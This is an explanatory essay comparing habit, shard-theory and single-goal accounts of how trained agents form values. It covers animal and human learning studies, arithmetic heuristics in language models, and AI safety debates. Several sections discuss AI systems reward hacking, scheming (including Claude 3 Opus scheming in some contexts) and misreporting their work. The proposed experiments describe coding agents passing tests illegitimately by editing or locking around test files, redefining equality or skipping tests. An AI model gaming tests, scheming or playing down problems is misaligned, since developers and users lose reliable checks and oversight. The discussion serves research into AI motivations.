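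More recent experiments have had some success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone-app game in which longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a session of about an hour, though its first experiment excluded about half of the participants and a revised version excluded about 30%.

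Behavior that looks habitual in people may instead be controlled by knowledge of its outcomes. *Kicking the habit* (2018) applied alternative tests to a procedure from de Wit's earlier work and consistently found that participants had this knowledge. Overall, the human evidence makes it likely that people have habits, but only weakly supports the idea that practice generally turns goal-directed behavior into habit.

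### Bags of heuristics in neural networks

The habit account gets better support from artificial neural networks, because researchers can look inside them and switch parts off. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models had neither learned a general procedure, like the column method taught at school, nor memorized the answers.

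They examined four models, focusing on Meta's Llama3-8B. To find the components responsible for arithmetic, they ran the model on one problem, replaced a single component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. The components that mattered accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the answers right.

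Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every answer in that range. Others responded when, for example, a number was even or fell within a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but many small pushes toward 158 add up. Roughly,

score(r, x) ≈ Σₙ hₙ(x) · vₙ(r)

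where x is the problem, r is a possible answer, hₙ(x) is how active neuron *n* is on that problem, and vₙ(r) is the push it gives to that answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognizable rule.

The sum has the same form as in the earlier example of bidding shards, but here each push acts directly on a response instead of a predicted outcome. The arithmetic network therefore resembles a set of competing habits.

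Switching neurons off confirmed that the model relied on the heuristics. When the researchers silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. The model still got many of these problems right because several unrelated rules support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with publicly available snapshots from its training, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage they examined, so the heuristics hadn't replaced an earlier algorithm. In Llama3-8B, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the combined push of these neurons toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. Its errors therefore didn't come from a lack of applicable rules.

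Nikankin and colleagues mention that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also relied on many heuristics. But small networks trained only on modular addition, the kind used to tell time on a clock, can learn a genuine algorithm. The models in the arithmetic study also process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes a digit-by-digit method hard to learn, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that process single digits might differ.

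Later work has complicated the result for large models too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models, including two from the earlier work, and found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add by combining positions on the helix, much like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock, which is closer to a single algorithm. The two descriptions may be compatible, since neurons that read different parts of a helix could look like separate rules when examined one at a time.

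Even if a bag of heuristics is the right description of how a model does arithmetic, it leaves open what, if anything, the model aims at. A coding agent might use a bag of heuristics to predict that an edit will make the tests pass, then choose the edit because of that prediction. That agent would have a goal even though it is made of heuristics. The arithmetic finding does show that competent behavior is weak evidence for a unified process behind it, which is the part of the habit account's argument it supports best.

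### Shallow heuristics and interlocking ones

If shards are also made of simple rules, shard theory may seem to be the habit account under a new name. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has made roughly this criticism, discussed in a later section. Alex Turner replies that people who assume networks are just heuristics usually have in mind an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions". He describes shards as heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence and agency. He is also interested in the order in which they form. For example, the baby's turn toward the juice behind her was rewarded only because it triggered a grab she had already learned.

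The arithmetic neurons look more like shallow heuristics, since many of them favor an answer in parallel. But some respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often pass information to later layers instead of favoring particular answers. So shallow and interlocking heuristics seem to differ in degree, and real networks probably contain both.

Habits can also interlock without forming a goal. The driver's 20 responses interlock because each one brings her to the junction where the next one applies, but she would still drive to the empty building. Linked heuristics count against the habit account only if they also respond to predicted outcomes. Turner's distinction helps explain how a shard could grow out of habits, but experiments are needed to determine whether one has done so in a given agent.

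### Cues that bring an outcome to mind

One well-studied effect in animals is hard to explain as a simple habit. Eder (2016) describes the usual design, in which an animal goes through two separate kinds of training. In one, a first signal comes before one food and a second signal before another, regardless of what the animal does. In the other, there are no signals, and one response earns the first food while another response earns the second. Finally, the signals come on while the animal can make either response, but neither produces food. The animal tends to choose the response that used to earn the food paired with the current signal. Psychologists call this *specific Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* because learning about the signals carries over to actions.

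Because the signal and the response had never occurred together, reward could not have linked them directly. They had only the food in common, so something in the animal must represent that particular food.

However, the effect often survives when the food loses its value. Peter Holland reported this in rats in 2004, and Rescorla found it in a related design where the signal had originally indicated when a different response would be rewarded. Pairing the food with illness did not weaken the signal's influence on the new response. De Wit and colleagues describe similar results in people. A popcorn cue led participants to favor the popcorn key even after the popcorn had lost its value, although they adjusted to the loss when no cue was present.

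Experiments that devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill of it have given conflicting results. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, found that specific transfer persisted after this treatment, while general transfer, in which a signal for one food makes an animal work harder for another, disappeared. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, found that satiety disrupted specific transfer. They point out that eating a lot of one food may also dull an animal's response to that food's taste and smell. If so, their result need not mean that transfer depends on the food's value.

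In people, the outcome's value seems to matter at least some of the time. Eder found in *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation* (2016) that cues stopped prompting people to seek a food once it had become aversive. Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues also argue in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (2019) that the effect is goal-directed in people. For instance, a person might take the cue as a hint about which key currently produces the reward.

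A defender of habits can answer that the thought of the food is another cue. The signal brings the pellet to mind, and that thought triggers the response that used to go with the pellet. The rat need not want the pellet or expect the response to produce it. This stretches the strict habit account, which allows no mental representation of the outcome, but it explains well why making the food disgusting often doesn't change the signal's effect.

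Transfer is therefore an intermediate case, but it differs from a shard. The signal activates a representation of an outcome, which influences what the animal does whether or not the outcome is still worth having. By contrast, a developed juice-shard should stop promoting juice-seeking if juice became disgusting and the shard had learned this.

### Goals selected by habit

A closer match is an experiment in which habit apparently selected a goal and planning found the means. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris started from the observation that planning adapts faster than habit but takes more computation. An agent could get some of the benefits of both by choosing a goal based on past reward and planning only how to reach it.

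The task tested this with a series of choices for money. Some actions usually led to one intermediate state, here called blue, and others to a green one. Any action could also occasionally lead to a red state instead, with the same probability. Suppose a participant picks an action that usually leads to blue, lands in red by chance and wins money there. The win would give a careful planner no reason to aim for blue next time, since aiming for green is just as likely to lead to red, but a habit attached to the action would make the participant repeat it.

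On the critical trials, the earlier action was unavailable and participants had to choose between others. After a win, they were more likely to choose one that led to blue. The reward had strengthened a tendency to aim for blue as well as the action they had taken, and they used what they knew about the task to find another way to reach blue.

This is the closest experimental precedent for a shard, because reward strengthened the pursuit of an outcome while leaving the means open. Similarly, in shard theory, past reinforcement determines which shards are active, and the planner then looks for a way to get what they favor. But people in the task selected one goal at a time, whereas several shards can influence the same plan. The task also did not test whether the tendency to aim for blue would disappear in a different setting.

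In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested how closely such "goal habits" resemble ordinary ones. They had 86 people judge the main color, main shape or direction of motion in a field of moving shapes, depending on a symbol in the center. Correct answers under one rule earned money 85% of the time, compared with 15% under the other two. Every trial included color, shape and motion, and all three rules used the same two keys, so reward could not simply strengthen the link from an image to a key press.

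After a six-minute break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing they could no longer win money. They were still slightly better at the rule that used to pay: their odds of answering correctly were 15% higher, and they responded about 1.7% faster. But they were not reliably worse at switching to the other rules. Reward had left an advantage that persisted after the payments stopped, without the rigidity that usually defines a habit. This favors the shard account a little, although the advantage was small and was measured only minutes after the rewards ended.

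A defender of habits could reply to Cushman and Morris that habit still determines the important choice, which is what to aim for. The participants aimed for blue because of a past win that gave them no good reason to, much as the professor headed for the closed door. Shard theorists can agree with most of this. They disagree about what happens after the aim is set, because the participants then chose a new means to the same result.

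A stronger objection is that the participants did very little planning. They only had to know which actions usually led to blue, so they might have learned to treat those actions as a group, with reward for one spreading to the others. A habit attached to the group would produce the same choices without anyone aiming for blue. To rule this out, an experimenter could give participants a route to blue they had never used, perhaps one they had only read about, and check whether a win made them more likely to take it.

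Habits and plans can also combine in other ways. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, consider the opposite arrangement, in which a goal-directed process selects a whole sequence of actions and the sequence then runs by habit. For example, an adult might decide to buy juice and then drive to the store on autopilot. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe people as planning a few steps ahead and then relying on habitual estimates of how good the resulting position is. These arrangements are all compatible, so evidence that habits play a part in a decision doesn't show that the decision lacks a goal.

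Cushman and Morris's participants also wanted money throughout the task. They may have aimed for blue on one trial and green on another for that same reason, whatever led them to pick each color.

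## The case for a single goal across contexts

Defenders of the single-goal account suspect that many values that seem local to one context are like the colors in Cushman and Morris's task, which were only means to money. A coding agent that edits tests and flatters users may likewise be doing both to get a high score. If so, it would look for a third method when given a third kind of task.

### What varied training selects for

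Chan argues for a general aim on the grounds that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for reward, or *proxies*, match reward in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could come to pursue any of 1,000 proxies, and that each has an 80% chance of matching reward in any new kind of task. After 10 kinds of task, about 107 proxies match in all 10 (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰). After 30 kinds, about one matches in all 30. An aim at reward itself also matches in all 30, so training should increasingly favor it.

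Chan bases this intuition on research into robust classifiers, where rebalancing the data and retraining usually removes many misleading correlations. He doesn't think reward-seeking is inevitable. He adopts a comparison by Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, who likens "the agent seeks reward" to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that is wrong in places but good enough for most purposes.

Turner replied that training can reinforce only what an agent does. For example, a glitch in the video game StarCraft might give a million points to any player who makes 300 precise moves in a row. An agent playing the game would almost never stumble on the sequence, so training would never strengthen a tendency to exploit it, however large the reward. In the exchange with Chan, Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to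 it, and about a 60% chance that reward would matter to them at least somewhat.

Byrnes raised a different objection, that programmers don't want their systems to chase reward in unintended ways and can redesign the training until it stops happening. Chan answered that programmers must judge the result by some second measure, so the whole process selects for agents that do well on both measures. Turner thought selection by the second measure was far too weak to matter. Choosing the best of 12 training runs supplies at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, and no update adjusts the network toward the second measure.

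The elimination argument also has a gap that none of these replies fills. It rules out only proxies that an agent pursues in every context. An agent could match the reward in every task by seeking red objects in mazes, passing tests in code and approval in chat, and adding tasks would just add more proxies. A defender has to explain why varied training would produce a single goal instead of a different proxy for each context.

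### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a hedged explanation in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions and may be active only in some contexts. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

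Their example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from a grading model. They draw a causal graph in which the agent's actions affect the test results and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when the developer releases the AI. Influence also has effects, such as long-term power. To predict whether training will favor an aim, one finds the aim on the graph and asks whether pursuing it competently would also increase influence. Three families of motivation do as well as possible by this criterion.

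| | What the AI aims for | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness-seeker** | Reward, or influence over how the released AI behaves | Its aim is the thing that training strengthens, or a close cause of it |
| **Schemer** | Something that influence would make possible, such as more paperclips in the distant future | It has to survive training to get that influence |
| **Kludge** | A mixture of aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, some of them active only in certain contexts | Together, the aims cover whatever the reward depends on |

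Suppose a test is faulty and expects the wrong answer. A reward-seeker gives the wrong answer to get the reward. A schemer gives it to keep its influence, and a kludge may give it because one of its aims is to pass tests, including faulty ones. All three behave the same way in training, so they get the same reward.

Shard theory's agents are kludges, and so are agents made of habits, because Mallen and Shlegeris allow a kludge to contain rote patterns and fixed rules. Their argument against kludges therefore applies to both rival accounts.

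The argument is that training on new kinds of tasks favors a general goal over local ones. Say a developer adds tasks in which the AI must negotiate a purchase. A kludge of local aims has none suited to negotiation yet. If the AI also has a slight general tendency to seek reward, and can work out what the grader will like, that tendency produces good actions immediately, and training strengthens it. This repeats with each new kind of task, so the general tendency gains influence in every setting, while a local aim gains it only in its own. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn to predict text, where a general rule is reinforced more than a memorized sentence because it helps with more passages.

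This is the best reason to expect a single goal to replace a patchwork of local values, but it applies only if the agent already knows what would earn reward in the new setting, which the baby with the juice did not, and if new settings keep arriving. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one aim for each would be enough, as Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge. Following local rules is also faster than reasoning about reward from scratch each time. Training also ends before only the best-scoring motives are left, and many current models probably finish it without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned reward.

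In 2026, Mallen developed the idea on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* attributes the appeal of both fitness-seeking and scheming to simplicity, since each needs only one goal for all contexts. But a schemer must also reason that it should pursue reward only as long as doing so serves its long-term goal. Training never requires the model to apply that condition, so the model may lose it and become a plain fitness-seeker.

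A model can have the same motive in every context without all its copies trying to bring about the same state of the world. A typical reward-seeker wants reward for what it is doing now, so two copies of the same model want different things. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that one copy would happily report another if that earned a reward. Schemers' goals can also vary across contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, which schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. The model might have cared about both all along, but they think people assume too readily that a schemer must have the same long-term goal everywhere.

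Redwood Research argues that current AIs are moving toward fitness-seeking, citing cases in which they write expected answers into their code, train on test data or play down problems in their work. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. A kludge would explain these cases about as well. In a short clarification of the model in May 2026, Mallen complained that people often fail to separate cheating from the motive behind it. A competent reward-seeker would find creative new ways to get reward as they became available, whereas a kludge tuned to its training probably wouldn't pursue highly unprecedented strategies. If so, one truly new method of cheating would be better evidence of a general aim than many familiar ones.

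Mallen also wished he had said more clearly what the model leaves out, especially the effect of an AI's reflection on its motives. He thinks this reflection might be the main cause of those motives.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

Researchers can ask a model what it prefers and check whether its answers fit a single ranking, rather than reasoning about what training should produce. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025 with 23 language models and 500 outcomes described in short texts. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred.

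Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allows for some noise. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and predicts the chance that the model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time. The fitting procedure searches for the values of μ and σ² that best reproduce the choices.

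The fit could easily have been poor, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the formula has only two numbers per outcome to account for the choices among them. It can't account for a model that prefers a holiday to a car, a car to a piano and a piano to a holiday, because no scale can place each of the three above the next. Here, "coherent" means that a model has fairly definite preferences, that they rarely run in circles, and that one scale predicts them well. Larger and more capable models were more coherent.

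This result is evidence against the idea that language models answer such questions with unrelated habits, each triggered by its own wording, but it is much weaker evidence against shards. The toddler who chose between juice and her grandfather has a coherent ranking in the kitchen and the opposite one in the living room. An experimenter who questioned her only in the kitchen would fit one scale to her choices and find no contradictions. Mazeika and colleagues similarly used much the same question format throughout, and later studies have found that the fitted utilities shift with context. Stating a preference between two sentences is also quite different from working to bring about an outcome.

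### One character with many aims

Behavior might also be consistent across contexts because it comes from one character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) takes this view of AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. A language model first learns to predict text, and doing this well requires modeling the people and fictional characters in that text. Further training then makes one character, the Assistant, more definite. Users mostly interact with this character, whose beliefs, preferences and temperament explain what the product does.

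On this model, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so training the Assistant to give an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Marks and colleagues use this to explain *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow bad training produces broad bad behavior. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious in general. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing what the user asked for is not evidence of malice.

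On the single-goal account, we predict an action by working out which option would achieve the most of the same outcome in every context. The persona model has us consider what this kind of individual would do, and an individual can want many things without a fixed tradeoff between them. A doctor in a novel may be gentle on the ward and merciless at chess, and readers will find both in character, although no single outcome explains both.

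The persona model and shard theory also differ on how values spread. Under shard theory, a shard should be most active in situations like those that formed it, whereas under the persona model, a trait of the Assistant should appear wherever such a character would show it, even in situations very unlike the training. Emergent misalignment is hard to explain with a simple version of shard theory because insecure code and threats to humanity have almost nothing in common as contexts. A shard theorist could reply that both involve a concept such as malice, much as Pope and Turner might say of the person who gives up bacon. That reply works, but it makes "similar context" a much looser idea.

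Context can still matter when a model plays a single character. Marks and colleagues describe research in which some conversations, including emotional ones, caused models to drift away from the Assistant character. If people's values depend on context, a faithful imitation of a person should reproduce that dependence. An Assistant modeled on ordinary human kindness might, like most people, feel more strongly about the child in the pond than about a distant one.

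Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains the system. The underlying network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, or it might be like a neutral simulation in which only the Assistant has aims. If the network has hidden aims, finding that the character is consistent would not show whether those aims are consistent too.

### One shard taking over

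A defender of the single-goal account can accept that reinforcement first produces many contextual values but deny that they last. Shard theory itself, as Chan describes it, includes the claim that more agentic shards will eventually take control, meaning shards that have a specific goal and pursue it strategically in all contexts. The health-shard that steers a shopper around the sweets, and so cuts off the sweets-shard's reinforcement, is on its way to becoming such a shard.

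Chan illustrates the result with a toy model. Each shard has a strength, and the agent follows a shard's advice with a probability that depends on all the strengths. For the shopper, with *s* for the strength of the sweets-shard and *h* for that of the health-shard, the chance of following the sweets-shard is

P(sweets) = eˢ / (eˢ + eʰ)

This function is called a *softmax*. Suppose the sweets-shard starts out much stronger than the health-shard, but the shopper never reaches the sweets. The sweets-shard then gains no strength, while reinforcement keeps strengthening the health-shard.

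| Health-shard (*h*) | Sweets-shard (*s*) | Chance of following the sweets-shard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 12% |
| 7 | 3 | 2% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.2% |

The sweets-shard loses nearly all its influence without getting weaker. Chan adds that methods for keeping networks simple may also remove circuits that are no longer used, which would speed up the process.

But the formula has no term for context, and adding one changes the result. Suppose that a friend leads the shopper into the aisle after all, and that the health-shard is only 20% active there. Its effective strength is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 3 for the fully active sweets-shard, and the chance of following the sweets-shard rises back to about 77%. Avoiding the aisle has kept the sweets-shard inactive, so the shopper has never practiced resisting it. A complete takeover requires the winning shard to be active in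 every context, which Chan's definition of an agentic shard already includes. The toy model shows how such a shard would win, but not how a shard that began in one context becomes active in all of them.

Chan expects agents to become more coherent over time but is unsure how this will happen. One shard might come to dominate, or several might merge in a way that resolves their conflicts.

### Merging by agreement

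Turner thinks merging is likely for agents that can understand and change themselves. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. Sometimes the dog-shard makes the agent daydream about dogs when it should be working, and it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have. By the standards of both shards, it would do better to stop daydreaming. Turner expects that the agent, given enough time and the ability to modify itself, will adopt a way of deciding that no longer undermines its own goals.

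He therefore agrees that a wide range of shard-based agents would settle into something like maximizing expected utility, the standard model of a rational agent with one ranking of outcomes. This is a large concession to the single-goal account, but he considers it a mild claim. The agent would construct the ranking to get what it already cares about, and would reject any version whose absurd results it could foresee, such as a universe filled with things that barely count as dogs. It also wouldn't spend effort becoming consistent about situations it never expects to meet.

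Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had asked Turner about this, wondered why the process would stop short of an explicit utility function covering both values. Such a function would guarantee that the shards never conflicted, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with others like it. Dai also doubted that the result would be safe. Shards may not be capable of choosing a good utility function, the one they choose may suit the AI but not people, and competition could push AIs into unifying before they are ready.

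Turner's conditions matter. A thermostat can't notice that it would get more of what it regulates by making a deal with another thermostat, so some part of the agent must be able to compare its behavior across contexts, and the agent must be able to act on the comparison. People can make the comparison but are poor at acting on it, which may be why someone can know for years that they work badly when daydreaming and still daydream. Agents like that would keep their contextual values all their lives instead of moving on to a single goal.

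### The diamond debate

The fullest account of how merging might happen comes from a thought experiment about diamonds. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had posed the problem of designing an AI that would definitely maximize the amount of diamond in the world. They chose diamond because it is simpler than human values, and hoped that by solving the problem they would learn how to aim a mind at any target.

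In 2022, Turner told a story about an easier task, training an AI to make a lot of diamonds. Developers reward a robot for approaching diamonds but not other objects. The robot then works through increasingly hard tasks, each with a diamond at the end. The finished AI has a strong diamond-shard and other shards for power, reward, games and human approval. The diamond-shard has several parts, including one for acquiring diamonds and another for looking at them.

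The AI's shards conflict at first. When diamonds are nearby, the AI goes to look at them and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have collected the 100 first and looked at the others afterward, so the shard that favors looking would have lost nothing. The AI notices such cases and changes its behavior to avoid them. Eventually the shards active at the time agree on one utility function that applies in every context and gives heavy weight to diamonds.

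Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute didn't believe the ending. He thought the robot would also come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds, along with things connected to thinking efficiently. His main objection was that no one can tell from an agent's present values which of them will survive reflection. Many people care about others mainly when they are right in front of them. A person who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide that nearby people deserve no more care than distant ones were getting. Similarly, someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may well decide, on reflection, to act on the unease.

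Turner agreed that the outcome was sensitive to how reflection goes, but denied that it was arbitrary. An agent that chooses mainly by how many diamonds will result won't adopt a utility function that it foresees would produce hardly any. He thought a value such as enjoying mockery is vulnerable because it clashes with other strong values that influence reflection, such as kindness. A shard for making staples would compete with the diamond-shard only for materials and energy, which the agent could divide between the two.

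His reply is persuasive for an agent that has diamonds in mind while it reflects. But as a commenter on Soares's criticism pointed out, reflection is a context too. Years of reward at the end of mazes might produce a diamond-shard that is very active in mazes and barely active when the AI reconsiders its values. Another commenter expected aims connected with planning, such as doing science or gaining power, to have an advantage because the machinery used for planning would also carry out the reflection. A passing urge for ice cream lacks that advantage. Most people who feel it plan around it rather than conclude that eating ice cream is one of the basic goods in life.

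Soares and Turner disagree more about whether anyone could predict which unified goal an advanced AI would end up with than about whether it would end up with one. If Turner is right that the active shards make the agreement, the content of a goal that applies in every context could depend on the context in which the agent formed it.

### Values that become special cases

In merging as Turner describes it, an agent keeps its old values and settles how to balance them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can instead replace its values with simpler, broader ones, and come to represent the old values as special cases of the new. A person might start with separate concerns for a brother, a neighbor and a child in a pond, and come to see all three as cases of caring about welfare in general. Ngo has suggested that ordinary moral concerns can combine in this way into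 a thoroughly utilitarian outlook. Singer uses the pond example to encourage readers to generalize their concerns like this, and those who accept his argument start sending money abroad. Ngo considers systematization the most plausible way for advanced AIs to acquire broad goals that would give them a reason to take over.

Few of Singer's readers go that far, which suggests that people feel only modest pressure to systematize. Ngo explains the pressure by saying that an agent with two conflicting rules has no procedure for deciding between them. One reader asked why the agent couldn't just follow whichever rule feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. Bidding works essentially this way, and it does produce a decision. An agent that wants its decisions to be consistent from one day to the next would have a reason to look for a better procedure, but some agents may not value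 consistency.

### The hole in the middle

Both merging and systematization require sophisticated participants, but shard theory starts with very simple ones. A commenter on Turner's diamond story preferred the theory to both of its rivals but complained that it had "a big hole in the middle". It starts with rules such as "IF diamond nearby, THEN approach" and ends with parties that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. AI researchers had long been unable to explain how a bag of heuristics turns into a rational agent, and in the commenter's view shard theory had only moved the problem inside the head. Ngo similarly thought that shard theorists were so intent on rejecting the picture of a single rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question about shards, which was how goal-directed agents emerge from combinations of them.

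Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the commenter claimed, though still substantial. He thought the story of the baby whose reflexes grow into crude planning filled part of it. He did not think the later shards were best described as rational agents, but he admitted he was confused about how they are and aren't agentic. He told Ngo that he had written about the emergence of unified agents in the diamond story and in the exchange with Dai. He had meant to write more, but got stuck and burned out. He was also bothered that he hadn't yet confirmed that trained networks contain several situational shards at all, so he stopped working on the theory and turned to experiments on a maze-solving network.

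## Where the three accounts predict different behavior

An experiment on a trained network can favor one of the three accounts only if they predict different behavior. On ordinary coding tasks, all three predict the same edit to a failing test, so an experimenter has to change the situation.

Below, the *cue* is a failing test the agent can see, and the *usual route* is editing the test file. The shard steers the agent toward a passing result, and the single goal is a high score in every setting.

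| What the experimenter changes | Habit | Shard | Single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the test file | Tries the edit, then gives up | Finds another way to pass | Finds another way to pass |
| Makes passing worthless | Keeps editing | Stops only if the change affects the outcome the shard steers toward | Stops, if passing no longer raises the score |
| Shows no failing test, but leaves a passing result within reach | Does nothing about the tests | Rarely acts | Secures the passing result |
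| Offers a way to bring the cue about | Ignores it | Ignores it during other work, may take it while a test is failing | Takes it whenever it pays |
| Makes tasks less and less like training | Edits less often, always by the same method | Cheats less often, but still varies its methods | Cheats about as often, as long as it can see what scores |
| Reverses the order of training stages | The later response may replace the earlier one where cues overlap | Ends up with different values | Ends up with the same aim, given enough training |

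### Why the predictions differ

When the experimenter locks the test file, an agent with only a habit of editing it gets an error message. The agent may try again or respond in another way it learned in training, but nothing directs it toward making the test pass. An agent that represents a passing test as a goal can look for another way to get it, such as redefining "equal" or telling the test program to skip the test. The shard and single-goal accounts both predict this search, because the shard and the goal are both active while the test is failing. To rule out habit, the workaround must be new to the agent, since a trained habit could produce a familiar one.

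To remove the cue, the experimenter could ask the agent to write the user manual for the same project. The agent would learn from the instructions that tonight's test run counts toward its score, and from the project notes that one test checks for a wrong number. No failing test would appear on the screen, but the same edit would still make the test pass. An agent that wants a high score would have as much reason to make the edit as before. Nothing would trigger a habit, and a shard would be barely active, too weak to outweigh whatever favors continuing with the manual.

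But the notes are also part of the context, so reading about tonight's failure could activate the shard a little. The shard account therefore predicts some pursuit even without the cue, and more when the notes describe the failure more vividly.

An experimenter could also let the agent choose between writing another manual and repairing code with failing tests. An agent with the single goal of scoring well should choose the repair if it expects a better score there, and switch to the manual once manuals score higher. A habit of editing tests doesn't predict either choice. The offer should be new to the agent, because training might otherwise have rewarded the choice itself, as it rewarded the crying in Udell's lollipop story.

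The shard account predicts that the agent's answer depends on when the offer comes. During the manual job, the shard is too weak to push the agent toward work that would activate it. In the middle of a failing repair, the shard is active and may push the agent to accept another repair because that would lead to more passing results. If the agent accepts in one setting and declines in the other for the same pay, its choice depends on its current context, since an agent with a single goal would give the same answer both times.

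An experimenter can also make the tasks gradually less like those in training. The agent might start with a familiar programming language, then get an unfamiliar one, then a spreadsheet that checks its own totals, then an essay with a grading checklist. The habit and shard accounts both predict that the trained behavior will weaken as the tasks change. To tell them apart, the experimenter can block the usual route at every step, since a shard that still influences the agent should lead it to find another way.

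The decline can be sudden. Suppose, using the additive formula from the toddler example, that the shard's bid for a passing result is 10 times its activation, and a constant influence toward following instructions bids 4 against cheating. The agent then cheats whenever the shard's activation is above 0.4. If activation fell from 0.9 to 0.5 over several steps, the agent would keep cheating, but a slight further fall to 0.4 would stop it. A sudden stop is therefore no evidence against a shard, and steady cheating over several steps is weak evidence for a single goal unless the steps go far enough.

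Training two copies of a model on the same stages in opposite orders tests how values form. One copy trains first on coding and then on conversations that people rate, and the other does the reverse. On the shard account, the order should affect the final values, because values from the first stage influence what the agent tries in the second, and reward can strengthen only what it tries. Defenders of the single-goal account who argue from selection expect both copies to end up with the same aim if training is long and varied enough.

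This is the weakest of the six tests, because habits can depend on order too, and so could a single goal that forms early and persists. The experimenter would also need to train several copies in each order, to separate the effect of order from that of random starting values. Chan noted that small networks trained on the same modular addition problems settled on different internal solutions when only those starting values differed.

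### A two-by-two experiment

A shard differs from both a habit and a single goal by combining flexible means inside the triggering context with little pursuit outside it. Locking the file can't distinguish a shard from a single goal, and removing the cue can't distinguish it from a habit, so the experimenter has to vary both the cue and the route in the same agent.

The two contexts are the repair job and the manual job, and in each the test file is either open or locked. The rates below are invented and show the percentage of runs in which the agent gets the test to pass by any illegitimate method.

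| | Habit | Shard | Single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing test shown, file open | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Failing test shown, file locked | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| No failing test shown, file open | 3 | 5 | 85 |
| No failing test shown, file locked | 3 | 4 | 78 |

Suppose the experimenter does 40 runs in each of the four conditions. A measured rate will vary by chance, and its typical error, the *standard error*, is

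SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true rate and n is the number of runs. With 40 runs, this is 4.7 percentage points for a rate of 90%, 6.3 points for 80% and 3.4 points for 5%. The standard error of a difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference is detectable if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Detectable with 40 runs? |
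|---|---|---|---|
| Habit and shard, failing test shown, file locked | 75 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Shard and single goal, no failing test shown, file open | 80 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Shard and single goal, no failing test shown, file locked | 74 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Shard with the file open and locked, failing test shown | 10 | 7.9 | No |
| Single goal with and without the failing test, file open | 5 | 7.4 | No |
| Habit and shard, no failing test shown, file open | 2 | 4.4 | No |

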